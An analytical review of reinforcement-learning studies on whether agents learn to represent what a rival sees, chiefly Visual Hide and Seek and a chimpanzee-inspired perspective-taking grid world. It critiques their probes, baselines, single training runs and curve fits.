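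*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (Anand, Racah and colleagues), a probing study also from 2019, reports its methods and comparisons more fully. The researchers tested how well various networks encode facts about 22 video games, such as the position of a ball. They collected frames from two specified sources, an agent acting at random and a trained PPO agent. They trained each probe on 35,000 frames and tested it on 10,000, with no duplicates between the two sets, and left out facts that hardly varied. They also reported scores for a constant answer, a random network and a network trained directly on the labels, which gives a practical ceiling. For the game Breakout, these scores were 0.17, 0.51 and 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Visual Hide and Seek* has only the random-network comparison, so the remaining 5% of errors in the best variants could reflect either gaps in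 what the hider learned or frames in which the answer wasn't visible.

The paper also doesn't report the number of training runs, although a caption describes each variant's point on a graph as one policy. Reinforcement learning can produce quite different results when the same training starts from different random weights. *CRAX* (2026), a set of benchmark tasks for safe reinforcement learning, reports that the confidence interval, averaged over its tasks, narrowed from about 90% with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. With three runs, the order of the competing methods was still unclear for most of training. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), a study of PPO agents that forage among predators, pooled 7,978 decisions from five trained agents in one of its analyses. A single run per variant can't show how much results vary between runs, and more test frames would not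 help, because they would all come from the same network. The first author's doctoral thesis, *Towards Generalist Robots through Visual World Modeling* (Chen, 2022), has a chapter on a network built specifically for visual perspective taking but none on this game.

With only one training run per variant, the ranking below the top three is unreliable. The basic and faster hiders, at 75% and 78%, could easily change places in a second run. Single runs are less of a problem for the claim that high accuracy for H can arise at all, since three separately trained networks scored within half a point of one another.

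## Which training conditions produce the representation

All seven hiders had the same network and learning algorithm, so the wide spread in probe accuracy for H came from the game, the reward or chance. Chen and colleagues attribute it to handicaps. They argue that a hider with a big advantage can get by on simple reactions, and one with a severe weakness never learns to play. A moderately handicapped hider can learn the game but has to learn richer features to compensate.

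### The parabola

Their main evidence is a graph with one point per variant, showing survival time against probe accuracy for H, and a parabola fitted to the points. Fitting it means choosing a, b and c in

accuracy = a + b × steps + c × steps²

so that the squared vertical distances from the points to the curve add up to as little as possible. The handicap hypothesis needs a negative c, which makes the curve rise and then fall.

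Fitting a parabola to the published averages gives a negative c, with accuracy peaking at 90% at about 229 steps. The curve explains 39% of the variance in accuracy between variants, which is unimpressive for three parameters fitted to seven points. Under the usual statistical assumptions, a parabola would fit at least this well about 37% of the time even if accuracy were unrelated to survival. The share of variance explained falls to 30% when each hider is measured by its gain over the untrained network instead of by raw accuracy.

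The shape also depends on a single hider. Without the slower hider, which lasted 73 steps on average, c becomes positive, so the best-fitting parabola opens upward. The hider with the lowest accuracy, 63.17%, lasted 406 steps, and the two that lasted longer both scored higher.

Chen and colleagues write that a hider that always evades capture has poor features, but none of their hiders did. The most successful one survived 45% of its episodes, and the longest average was 526 steps out of 1,000. The "too strong" end of the curve is therefore mostly extrapolation. The "too weak" end includes only the slower hider, whose 81% accuracy is higher than that of the basic and faster hiders.

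Survival time is also a doubtful measure of handicap. The hider with the visibility reward lasted 236 steps, compared with 500 for the basic hider, which places it among the moderately handicapped hiders near the peak of the curve. But it had the same speed, maps and opponent as the basic hider, and only the slower hider was at a physical disadvantage to the seeker. The visibility hider may have survived for less time because its reward also depended on something besides survival.

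### Changing one factor at a time

Pairs of variants that differ in one respect say more about causes than a curve through all seven.

| Starting variant | Change | Average steps | Accuracy for H | Gain over untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Slower hider | 500 → 73 | 75.17% → 81.08% | 10.75 → 12.16 |
| Basic | Faster hider | 500 → 526 | 75.17% → 77.92% | 10.75 → 17.75 |
| Visibility reward | Faster hider | 236 → 406 | 94.92% → 63.17% | 28.75 → 3.17 |
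| Basic | Unpredictable seeker | 500 → 277 | 75.17% → 94.58% | 10.75 → 29.66 |
| Unpredictable seeker | Random maps | 277 → 291 | 94.58% → 95.00% | 29.66 → 23.83 |
| Basic | Visibility reward | 500 → 236 | 75.17% → 94.92% | 10.75 → 28.75 |
| Faster hider | Visibility reward | 526 → 406 | 77.92% → 63.17% | 17.75 → 3.17 |

The main alternative to the handicap hypothesis is that a network learns to encode H when H is useful for choosing its next move. Chen and colleagues hint at this when they suggest that the three best hiders had more reason to attend to the seeker. A less interesting possibility is that the training conditions changed what the hiders had in view, which made the probe's test easier or harder, without changing how the network processes an image.

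Changing the hider's speed had no consistent effect on accuracy. Letting the hider accelerate cut its accuracy by 31.75 points when it earned the visibility reward, as the handicap hypothesis predicts. Without that reward, the same change raised accuracy by 2.75 points. This rise is within the margin of error for 1,200 test frames, about 3.4 points, but the hypothesis predicts a fall. Slowing the hider raised accuracy by 5.91 points, but the untrained network's accuracy also rose, by 4.50 points, and accuracy for S fell from 90.83% to 83.50%. These results only weakly support the claim in the paper's abstract that weaknesses "such as slower speed" cause more useful features to be learned.

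The 31.75-point drop is evidence against the usefulness explanation. A hider that earns more when the seeker can't see it should benefit from tracking H whatever its own speed, yet adding the visibility reward to the faster hider lowered its accuracy. The drop could come from one unusual training run, since accuracy for S was also poor in this variant. But the hider survived far longer than an untrained one, so its training had not failed outright.

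All three explanations fit the unpredictable seeker. It made the game harder, as the handicap hypothesis requires. It also made H more useful, because the habits a hider can learn from a fixed patrol on a fixed map help less against a seeker that searches at random. The test may also have become easier, because S and H will agree more often if an unpredictable seeker makes hiders keep watch instead of turning their backs as the basic hider does. The gap between the accuracies for S and H did shrink, from 15.66 points to 1.84. Running both networks on the same frames would separate this effect from a change in the network.

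Results from a cooperative game show more directly that unpredictable partners can make the same kind of network use its observations. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained four agents together to predict one another's actions. Agents that received no observations scored 8.94 and 9.23, close to the 9.97 and 9.59 of agents that could see their neighbours' last moves. All of them had settled into predictable habits. When the researchers replaced two of the four with scripted partners, every type of agent scored below 5. They then trained new agents alongside scripted partners that repeated a cycle of actions from a random starting point in each episode. Recurrent agents learned this version, memoryless ones did worse and blind ones failed. The successful agents' actions now depended much more on their observations. The comparison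 with hide-and-seek is loose, because these agents received no images and the researchers measured what the actions depended on, not what a probe could read.

Adding random maps to the unpredictable seeker hardly changed accuracy. Accuracy was already 95%, which left little room for improvement, so the result is only weak evidence against the handicap hypothesis. It does rule out the possibility that the network guesses H from a familiar background, because a network can't memorise exposed places that change from one episode to the next.

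The visibility reward raised accuracy for H by almost as much as the unpredictable seeker did, but the representation is less clearly emergent in this case because the reward contains the label. The critic is trained to predict that reward, so its prediction errors train the layers it shares with the actor to distinguish H from not H.

*Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that learning to predict reward can produce information about an opponent even when the reward doesn't state it explicitly. The researchers trained an encoder to predict an agent's own future rewards, then fitted a linear classifier to identify the opponent from the encoder's output. On 400 held-out episodes in each of three games, this classifier did consistently better than one using a randomly initialised encoder, which stayed near chance in a simple form of poker. The trained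 encoder was a purpose-built module, but a hider's critic has much the same task, and in any variant its predictions should improve if it can tell whether the seeker is about to chase the hider.

### Partners who differ in speed

The best controlled evidence on usefulness comes from a cooperative game. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) trained agents to play Overcooked, where two cooks share a small kitchen and earn rewards for delivering soups. The learning agent had a recurrent state and no objective except the reward. It played with a fixed partner that could either prepare ingredients or serve. Partners differed in their speed at each job, waiting one to nine time steps between actions. The learning agent could not observe these speeds directly, but it had an extra action that decided which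 job the partner did, so choosing well depended on knowing the partner's strengths.

Mon-Williams and colleagues paired the trained agent with 46 partners in five kitchens, for 20 episodes per combination. They trained linear probes to predict the partner's speed at each job from the agent's recurrent state, which they averaged from the start of the episode up to a given moment. At the start, the probes did no better than probes trained on random numbers, as expected, because the agent had not yet seen its partner work. Their accuracy rose as the episode went on.

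Varied experience alone was not enough to produce the highest probe accuracy. One control agent trained with a single, unchanging partner. Another trained with the full range of partners but could not choose their jobs. Its partner changed jobs halfway through, so the agent could still observe it at both. Probe accuracy rose during the episode in all three conditions. It was highest for the agent that had varied partners and could choose their jobs, lower for the agent with a single partner, and lowest for the agent that had varied partners but could not choose their jobs.

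The paper plots these accuracies without stating the values, so the size of the effect is harder to judge than its direction. It also lacks an untrained-network baseline. Learning to measure speed doesn't help an agent that has met only one partner, yet the probes could read some information about speed from its recurrent state. Some of that information probably requires no learning, since a fast partner changes the kitchen more quickly and any recurrent network's state will reflect that.

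Mon-Williams and colleagues tested the role of memory by comparing agents' performance rather than by probing their networks. A memoryless agent earned less reward than the recurrent agent trained with varied partners. The gap was much wider in a version of the task where agents could observe only their own square, their orientation and what they were holding, and where partners differed in how often they acted at random. In that version, the recurrent agent trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for the memoryless agent. These figures show that memory and varied training helped the agents play, but they don't measure what the networks encoded.

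In another test, the researchers swapped the partner halfway through a 600-step episode for one with the opposite strengths. The soup delivery rate recovered in all three kitchens, and the agent moved its new partner to the job that suited it. The agent's recurrent state also came to resemble its state in episodes played with such a partner from the start.

The appendix to Mon-Williams and colleagues' paper bears directly on the handicap hypothesis. The learning agent settled on a way of playing that ignored its partner's abilities when it was faster than the chosen setting, and struggled to learn an effective policy at all when it was slower. Chen and colleagues describe the same "sweet spot" in a different game. Mon-Williams and colleagues mention the pattern only to justify their choice of speed, and they give no measurements. They explain that a fast agent has less pressure to model its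 partner. On that explanation, the handicap matters because it makes modelling the partner more useful.

### A predictor built into the agent

Researchers can also supply information about an opponent directly and measure how much it helps. Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, did this in a game where two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid. Fog hides everything more than two squares away (thick fog) or five squares away (thin fog). They added a module that uses the agent's recent observations to predict a heatmap of the opponent's likely destinations, which the policy network takes as an extra input.

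Petran and Edelkamp trained this module explicitly, using finished games to label which food the opponent had reached. They also had to train it before the agent began to learn. In early trials without this step, the policy network learned to ignore the heatmap while its predictions were poor, and didn't start using it when they improved. The experiment can therefore show when knowing an opponent's goal helps an agent, but not when a network would learn to represent that goal unaided.

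The table gives the agent's advantage, in food items per game, over an otherwise similar agent without the module. The figures come from the training setting where both kinds of agent learned well. For the last column, Petran and Edelkamp replaced the heatmap with zeros after training. On the map with scattered food, two equal players can each expect 3.5 of the seven items.

| Opponent | Fog | Advantage with heatmap | Advantage with heatmap blanked |
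|---|---|---|---|
| Forager met in training | Thick | +0.64 | −0.47 |
| Forager met in training | Thin | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| New forager | Thick | +0.31 | −0.37 |
| New forager | Thin | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Tracker | Thick | +0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tracker | Thin | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The module helped against foragers, which go after food for themselves. It made almost no difference against the tracker, an opponent that sees through the fog and races to whichever food is nearest the learning agent. Petran and Edelkamp's explanation is that the agent can't tell from its own position which food a forager will go for, but the tracker's target depends on the agent's position, which the agent already knows. The module also added little on a second map with food packed into the centre. Its advantage there was at most 0.23 items wherever the ordinary agent learned well, because an agent that loses one item can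 easily reach another.

Blanking the heatmap eliminated the advantage in five of the six rows. The agent's own score fell most in thick fog against the familiar forager, from 3.33 items to 2.23. The trained policy was evidently using the prediction, and used it more when the agent could see less. However, the test overstates the value of the information. The policy never received an all-zero heatmap in training, so some of the loss comes from the unfamiliar input. This would explain why the blanked agent often did worse than one that never had the module.

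Results differed in a harder training setting, where the ordinary agent often learned badly. The agent with the module did better by 0.5 to 1.5 items and kept much of that lead when the module's output was blanked. Against the tracker in thick fog, its lead was 0.52 items both before and after blanking. The blanked module supplied nothing during play, so it must have helped the agent learn. Petran and Edelkamp could not determine whether the module's predictions helped or only its summary of past observations, which the ordinary agent lacked. They did only three training runs per setting, and several differences are no larger than the spread between runs.

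Like the tracker, a seeker targets the hider. The hider learns little by predicting where a chasing seeker wants to go, since it is heading for the hider. But a seeker gives chase only once it has seen the hider. The hider can't work out from its own position whether that has happened, so H is the part of the seeker's intentions that is worth knowing.

### When knowing changes the best move

These studies fit a common condition: a network has reason to learn a fact about another agent when the fact changes which action is best. Decision theory puts a value on this. If Q(a, H) is the reward a hider can expect from action a, given whether the seeker sees it, then

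value of knowing H = E[max Q(a, H)] − max E[Q(a, H)],

where "max" picks the best action and E averages over H and not H. In the first term the hider chooses after learning H, and in the second it has to choose before. If the same action is best in both cases, the value is zero.

An invented example shows how this could make an intermediate condition work best. Suppose a hider can see the seeker, the seeker is equally likely to see the hider or not, and the hider can stand still or run. The percentages are the hider's chances of survival.

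| Hider | Stands still: unseen / seen | Runs: unseen / seen | Best result without knowing H | Best result knowing H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too slow to escape | 90% / 10% | 50% / 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Can escape with a head start | 90% / 10% | 70% / 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Can escape at any time | 90% / 90% | 70% / 70% | 90% | 90% |

Only the hider of middle speed gains from knowing H. The slow hider should stand still either way, because running doesn't save it once the seeker has seen it. The fast hider can safely stand still whatever the seeker sees. A moderate handicap can therefore make H useful to know, but so can an unpredictable opponent or control over a partner, and neither of these has to weaken the agent.

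*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives a stricter definition. A variable has a "response incentive" if every optimal policy responds to changes in it. In the paper's example, a lecturer decides whether to put a lecture online. The number of graduate students has a response incentive because the lecturer has a reason to take it into account and can do so. Reviews of the lecturer's recent papers don't have one. The definition covers only optimal policies, and the policy of a hider that loses more than half its games isn't optimal.

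Trained networks also learn information that brings them no benefit. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined agents in 37 cooperative game scenarios. The agents' actions depended to some degree on past observations as well as the current one in all 37, but agents with memory earned significantly more reward than memoryless ones in only 16. The threshold for dependence was low, since a score only had to exceed the average for shuffled data. Even so, a successful probe for H would not prove that H had helped the hider.

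A network will not necessarily encode information that would be useful to it. *SkyNet* (2026) describes agents for a card game in which some cards lie face down. Knowing the total of an opponent's hidden cards would presumably help a player, but linear probes on the ordinary agent's activations predicted it no better than guessing the average. After the developers added outputs trained to predict hidden aspects of the game, the best probe explained 17% of the variance.

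## Whether hiding behaviour follows the decoded visibility

A probe may decode information that an agent's behaviour does not depend on, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) argues the same for language models. A hider whose actions depend on H should behave differently in front of the seeker and behind it. Chen and colleagues recorded their hiders' behaviour, and the hider that acted most as if it tracked the seeker's view had the lowest probe accuracy for H.

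### Sorting the steps into eight states

Chen and colleagues ran each trained policy for 50,000 steps and used the game engine to sort every step into one of eight states, according to whether S, H and O were true. O means that the hider has an obstacle in view. For each state, they took the percentage of steps that a trained hider spent in it and subtracted the percentage for an untrained hider. If a trained hider spent 30% of its steps in a state and an untrained one spent 10%, the difference would be +20 points.

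The subtraction also reflects differences in episode length. Untrained hiders last about 41 steps, so 50,000 steps of their play contain more than a thousand short episodes, each starting with the agents facing each other. The first 41 steps of an episode make up at most 8% of the basic hider's play. A hider that merely survived longer would therefore spend a smaller share of its time in the states typical of an opening. Comparing steps at the same point in an episode would remove this effect.

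Chen and colleagues also measured how likely each hider was to pass from one state to another. Each of the eight states can change into any of the seven others, which makes 56 transitions. They plotted some of these and promised the rest in an appendix, but the 2019 appendix contains only the network's layers and more pictures of play.

### How four of the hiders behaved

The basic hider often entered the state "not S, H, O", in which the seeker sees the hider, the hider does not see the seeker, and an obstacle is in view. Chen and colleagues conclude that it learned to turn away and run while still in sight. The distance between the two agents nevertheless shrank gradually, even though this hider is a third faster than the seeker. The size of the arena may explain this. The hider crosses all 14 units in a straight line in seven seconds, gaining only 3.5 units on the seeker before it has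 to turn.

The slower hider favoured the state in which neither agent sees the other and an obstacle is in view (not S, not H, O). Chen and colleagues think it used obstacles to make up for being slower. That is plausible, but O means only that some obstacle is in the picture, and it may not be the one blocking the seeker's view.

One of Chen and colleagues' example episodes raises another doubt. They write that the slower hider found a design flaw in the game and stayed there "to live forever", but they don't describe the flaw. This hider survived only one of its test episodes, but that episode made up about 14% of all the steps it played in the test. If surviving episodes were as common in the 50,000-step sample, and the hider spent them out of sight at the flaw, they could account for much of its apparent preference for cover. OpenAI's hiders also exploited their simulator. According to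 *AI Finds A Way* (2026), an early version of that game had no outer boundary, and the hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers.

The faster hider was the most likely of the seven to go from neither agent seeing the other to both seeing each other. It moved towards the seeker while facing it, then retreated when the seeker came too close, so the distance between them rose and fell repeatedly. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reactive strategy that is viable for a fast agent.

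The faster hider with the visibility reward also produced an oscillating distance curve, but it approached the seeker from behind. It spent extra time in states where neither agent saw the other and in states where it saw the seeker but the seeker did not see it. It was also the most likely to go directly from the first of these states to the second. Chen and colleagues write that it learned to watch the seeker while staying outside the seeker's field of view.

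That last transition is weaker evidence than it seems. It begins with the seeker out of the hider's view, and a hider without memory can't base its next move on the heading of a seeker it doesn't see. If the seeker happens to be facing away with nothing in between, the hider can produce the transition just by turning towards it. Comparing the transitions out of S, not H with those out of S, H is more informative, because a hider that uses H should keep watching a seeker that is looking elsewhere and leave when the seeker turns round.

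These four hiders also have the lowest probe accuracies for H, between 63% and 81%. Chen and colleagues say almost nothing about how the three hiders at about 95% behaved, beyond one example of a capture. Their analysis therefore can't show whether hiders with high probe accuracy use the seeker's blind side more skilfully.

### Why the watcher from behind scores lowest

The faster hider with the visibility reward had the lowest probe accuracy of the seven for both H (63.17%) and S (78.08%). The result for S is stranger, because the hider must detect the seeker to follow it by sight. Either the network contains information that the probe missed, or the hider's behaviour depends less on seeing the seeker than it appears to.

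Probe accuracy is correlated with performance in some tasks. In *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024), agents that learned to solve sliding puzzles from images needed fewer steps to reach 80% success when probes of their networks were more accurate (correlation −0.81). But every move in these puzzles depends on where the pieces are, whereas a hider can survive for a long time without knowing H.

The link was much weaker in the experiments from *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026), where agents tried to steer a simple machine whose state they couldn't see. In one task, the machine emitted a string of 0s and 1s. The agent chose about half of them and earned a reward if the number of 1s ended up even, so its network needed to track whether the count so far was odd or even. Across the tasks, the shortfall in reward had little relation to how well a linear probe could read the state (rank correlation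 −0.29). In one of them, the probe did well but the agent earned only 41% of the best achievable reward.

Unbalanced labels are an unlikely explanation for the 63.17%, because they would raise a probe's accuracy, not lower it. They could, however, have inflated the scores of other hiders. Allchin corrects for imbalance with

recovery = (accuracy − majority) / (1 − majority),

where "majority" is the accuracy of always giving the more common answer. With a majority of 60%, the hider that reached 94.92% would have a recovery of 87%, but with a majority of 90% it would be only 49%. Publishing the majority rate for each hider would settle the matter, as would balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on H frames and on not-H frames.

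A more promising explanation is that this hider's own play supplied harder test frames. A hider that keeps just outside the seeker's view meets many borderline cases, where the seeker's heading is close to the 60-degree limit. A fast hider may also see the seeker from further away, which would make S harder to read. Running all seven networks on the same images would test this explanation. Allchin similarly tested frozen networks on random play. Of the 106 machines whose state the probe had failed to recover from the agents' own play, it failed again on 102, so the agents' behaviour had not caused most of those failures. In hide-and-seek, random play would supply mostly openings, so placing both agents at random positions and headings would be better. If the watcher's accuracy then rose to match the others, its own frames had lowered it.

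The probe may also have read the wrong layer. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes steering the plans of an agent that solves box-pushing puzzles by editing its activations. The edits worked very well at the first layer. At later layers, edits to the agent's planned movements worked better than edits to the boxes' planned movements. The best layer to examine can therefore depend on what is being decoded. In the hider, a linear probe may decode H more easily from the separate actor and critic branches than from the layers they share. Fitting a probe to every layer on the same frames would test this.

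Finally, this hider may follow a simple rule that has little to do with H. Its seeker patrols fixed waypoints on a fixed map, so the hider could learn a route that tends to trail the patrol, using the walls and obstacles in the picture to locate itself. It would then often end up behind the seeker without needing to encode S or H, which would explain both low scores. Running the trained hider against a seeker that visits the same waypoints in a different order would test this. If the hider no longer ended up behind the seeker, it had learned the route.

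A researcher could take another measurement without a probe by placing the seeker in view at a fixed distance, rotating it ten degrees at a time, and recording the probability the hider's policy assigns to each of its five actions. A sharp change near 60 degrees would suggest that the hider's actions depend on H, while a gradual change would suggest that they depend on how much of the seeker's front is showing. If nothing changed, the hider would be responding to something else, such as the seeker's distance or the surroundings. This would identify what the actions depend on, but tracing that dependence to particular activations would take a causal intervention.

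### Rules without a model of the seeker

A reactive rule maps the current image to an action without estimating what the seeker sees. The rules below are invented, but each could produce the main pattern in one hider's play.

| Hider | Rule | What the rule requires |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | If the seeker is in the picture, turn; otherwise, move forward | Detecting the seeker |
| Slower | Approach an obstacle and stop when it fills the picture | Detecting obstacles |
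| Faster | Approach the seeker when it looks small and retreat when it looks large | The seeker's size in the image |
| Faster with visibility reward | Approach the seeker's back and retreat from its front | The seeker's heading |

The first rule accounts well for how the basic hider turns and runs. Once the hider has turned far enough, the seeker leaves its view and the hider runs, whether or not anything is chasing it. Real prey may need little more than this when they are faster than their pursuer. *Optimal locomotor strategy for predator avoidance in fish prey* describes a model that reproduced encounters between lionfish and damselfish. Prey that swam faster than the predator did best by moving away from it, and a range of headings worked, so the prey needed to know where the predator was but not what the predator saw.

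The faster hider's approaches and retreats could come from a simple rule, though a hider that planned its moves might survive longer. In the simulations in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, planning improved the prey's survival significantly more when the prey could see a long way.

The hider watching the seeker from behind is the hardest pattern to explain this way. In *Binary Mixtures of Intelligent Active Brownian Particles with Visual Perception* (2025), simulated prey steered away whenever they sensed a predator. They gathered in front of it and were scarce behind it, partly because the predator was steering towards them. So a hider that only flees is unlikely to stay behind the seeker. The size rule doesn't explain the pattern either, because it is the same whether the hider sees the seeker's front or back.

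A rule about the seeker's body could explain the behaviour of the faster hider with the visibility reward. *Evolution of schooling drives changes in neuroanatomy and motion characteristics* reports that guppies inspected a model predator mostly from within 200 millimetres and around its tail, where the risk of attack is lower. A fish could do this by keeping near the tail, without estimating what the predator sees. But a hider that kept to the seeker's back would have to encode the seeker's heading, which determines H in frames with the seeker in view, so a probe should find H fairly easily. The body rule therefore doesn't explain the low probe accuracy for this hider, while a memorised route could explain both the accuracy and the behaviour.

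A simple rule that fits the behaviour still needs to be tested separately. Scrub jays often move hidden food later, in private, if another bird watched them hide it. van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’*, reproduced many such patterns in a model where stress makes birds hide more food and causes memory errors, with no reasoning about what rivals know. Thom and Clayton (2013), in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress*, then tested the model's central assumption, that stress makes birds hide more. They found no evidence for it, although their jays did preferentially move food that another bird had watched them hide.

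### Captures and missing memory

Chen and colleagues attribute many of the captures to missing memory, both of the map and of where the seeker was earlier. In their example from the variant with random maps, the seeker caught the hider because the hider "did not notice there was an obstacle behind it". A hider with memory might have remembered the obstacle if it had seen it earlier. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* reports that memory also mattered in another game with predators, where a foraging agent performed significantly worse when its recurrent network was replaced with a memoryless one.

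In another example, the faster hider rushed towards the seeker and ran into trouble before it could get away. This may be because the hider doesn't know its own speed, which a single image doesn't show. Forgetting the map or the seeker's position doesn't obviously explain it. The faster hider takes time to change speed. At four units per second, it would need two seconds and four units to stop, assuming it slows down at the same rate as it speeds up. If it can't tell how fast it is moving, it will sometimes turn back too late, even when it judges the seeker's distance and view perfectly.

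The slower hider's capture has less to do with memory. This hider tended to move backwards and had no time to react when the seeker reached it. Moving backwards can keep the seeker in view, but the seeker gains half a unit per second on this hider, so remembering where the seeker had been would not have been enough to outrun it.

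## Decoding what a rival sees in a food-competition game

A hider can survive through speed or luck, so its survival is weak evidence that it uses H. Behaviour is more informative in a game where the right move depends on what a rival can see, and psychologists had already designed such a game for chimpanzees.

*Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (Hare, Call and colleagues, 2000) describes a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee competing over two pieces of food. The Open University's *Chimpanzees' understanding of perception and knowledge* explains that the animals entered a middle room from opposite sides, and that small barriers there could hide food from one of them. Dominants took nearly all the food they could see and reach, but subordinates often got food that only they could see.

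A subordinate could have done this by watching where the dominant went and taking the other piece. To rule that out, Hare and colleagues gave some subordinates a small head start, so they had to choose before the dominant entered the room. The team concluded that chimpanzees know what others can see and use that knowledge, though researchers still dispute this interpretation.

### The grid world

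Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) turned the experiment into a computer game in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A dominant agent, a subordinate agent and one piece of food occupy a grid, and only the subordinate learns. The dominant agent apparently stays in place, facing north, south, east or west, so the subordinate can't succeed by watching where it goes.

The subordinate earns 1,000 points for eating the food if the dominant can't see it and loses 1,000 if the dominant can. It also loses 0.1 points each step. An episode ends when the subordinate eats or after 100 steps, so a subordinate that never eats loses 10 points.

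Let F mean that the food is in the dominant agent's view. Both agents see a long way across a 180-degree field, and there are no obstacles, so comparing two coordinates is enough to determine F. For example, if the dominant agent faces north, F is true unless the food is further south than the agent.

The subordinate's network receives grids of 0s and 1s instead of pixels. The grids mark where each visible thing is and which squares the subordinate can see. The network receives the dominant's heading separately, as four numbers, one of which is 1. Unlike the hiders in *Visual Hide and Seek*, Labash and colleagues' agent gets its rival's position and heading directly, so their experiment tests whether it learns to combine this information with the food's position.

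F is also harder to guess than H was in hide-and-seek, where detecting the seeker could help a lot. The subordinate has both the dominant and the food in view at the start of every episode, so detecting them doesn't help it guess F. The dominant and the food start on different squares of the same 5-by-5 area, which allows 25 × 24 = 600 placements. Counting these placements for each heading gives the best accuracy possible when guessing F from different facts. This calculation is not in the paper.

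| Facts used | Best possible accuracy for F |
|---|---|
| Heading alone, or both positions without the heading | 58.3% |
| Heading and one of the two positions | 76.7% |
| Heading and both positions | 100% |

Always giving the more common answer also scores 58.3%. The figures are the same whether or not squares exactly level with the dominant count as visible to it.

### What the agents did

The network has one convolutional layer with six filters, two fully connected layers of 32 units, and an LSTM, a type of recurrent layer, with 128 cells. The LSTM gives the agent memory, which it needs because the food or the dominant can leave its view when the agent turns. The network learns to estimate how much reward will follow each move, and the agent usually picks the move with the highest estimate. Training lasted 20 million steps.

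Labash and colleagues compared first-person and map-like input. First-person input places everything relative to the subordinate's position and heading, so the scene rotates when the subordinate turns. Map-like input shows the grid as if from a fixed overhead camera. They also compared first-person moves (forward, backward, left and right) with compass moves (north, south, east and west), and tested all four combinations of input and moves from every possible starting position.

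| Input | Moves | Took the food when the dominant couldn't see it | Left the food when the dominant could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | First-person | 93.38% | 99.3% |
| Map-like | Compass | 78.49% | 95.89% |

The agent with map-like input and first-person moves did about as well as the one in the second row. The agent with first-person input and compass moves took the food in only 32.59% of the trials when doing so was safe.

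The best agent took the food in 93.38% of safe trials and 0.7% of unsafe ones. The 99.3% of unsafe trials in which it left the food would mean little alone, because an agent that never moved would score 100%. Weighted by how often each kind of trial occurs, the best agent made the right choice from about 96% of starting positions. It could not have exceeded 76.7% without using the dominant's heading, the dominant's position and the food's position together. The hide-and-seek study has no behavioural result as clear as this.

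### First-person input against a map

Labash and colleagues had reason to expect a map to help, because judging what the dominant sees means setting aside one's own position. They first tested this without movement, by removing the LSTM and training the network on labelled starting positions to predict whether F was true. With map-like input, the network passed 90% accuracy after 4 epochs (passes through the training data) and was close to perfect after 20. With first-person input, it reached only about 83% after 20 epochs, not far above the 76.7% that a network can reach while ignoring one of the positions.

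Memorisation may explain part of the map-like version's advantage. The 600 placements and four headings give 2,400 arrangements of dominant and food. In the map-like version, each arrangement appears 13 times, once for each row where the subordinate can start. Labash and colleagues trained on 80% of the examples and tested on the rest. If they split the examples at random, almost every arrangement in the test set also appeared in training, with the subordinate in a different row. A network could then have memorised 2,400 answers and ignored the subordinate. Memorising is harder with first-person input, because a different starting row shifts the dominant and the food across the grid. Keeping all copies of an arrangement on the same side of the split would show how much of the map's advantage remains.

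Under reinforcement learning, the result reversed, and only the agent with first-person input and first-person moves learned the task well. Labash and colleagues attribute this to the simple rules that the agent can use, such as "move forward when the food is ahead". An agent with a map has to work out where the food lies relative to itself before it can choose a move. An agent with first-person input and compass moves can see that the food is ahead, but not whether "ahead" is north or east. It could in principle keep track of its heading, because it always starts facing east and each move turns it to face the way it went, but its low score suggests that it rarely managed this.

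In an earlier version of the paper, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2019) tested only agents that used compass moves. They concluded that agents learn perspective taking more readily from a map, and that first-person input failed on all but the simplest of three tasks. When the researchers later added first-person moves, first-person input went from the worst kind of input to the best. The earlier agents had therefore probably failed because they had trouble getting to the food, not because they couldn't judge what the dominant saw.

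### Reading the dominant's view from each layer

Labash and colleagues then fitted a linear probe for F to each layer of the four trained agents, using linear discriminant analysis, which, like logistic regression, classifies activations by a weighted sum. The probes reliably decoded F in three of the four agents. Only one agent learned the task well, so at least two did worse even though F could be decoded from their networks. This fits the behaviour of the agents with map-like input, which mostly avoided unsafe food but often failed to collect safe food.

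Accuracy rose through the layers, peaked in the middle to late ones and fell slightly near the output. The paper gives the values only in a plot. It describes the peak as around "the last convolutional layer and the LSTM layer", but the network has only one convolutional layer, and the dominant's heading enters after it. Without the heading, no probe could score above 58.3% on starting positions. The researchers probably meant the last fully connected layer before the LSTM.

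Some rise is expected, because a weighted sum of the raw input can't produce F. Food north of the dominant should count towards "seen" when the dominant faces north and against it when the dominant faces south, but a weighted sum gives each position the same weight whatever the heading. One linear rule gets every case right for a single heading and gives the more common answer for the other three, which scores 69%. A linear probe can do much better only if some layer has already combined the heading with the positions nonlinearly.

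Some of that combining may not come from training, because a layer with random weights also mixes its inputs nonlinearly. Labash and colleagues included the raw input in their comparison, which shows how much a probe can read before the network processes it, but they report no baseline from an untrained network. Others could add one, since the code and trained models are public in the *APES PT* repository.

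The choice of frames also matters, but the paper doesn't specify which ones the probes used. Once the subordinate has begun to move, its position reveals its decision. A subordinate one square from the food has probably judged it safe, so a probe could predict F from the subordinate's distance to the food without using any information about the dominant. Using only first frames would avoid this problem, because the subordinate's starting row is unrelated to F.

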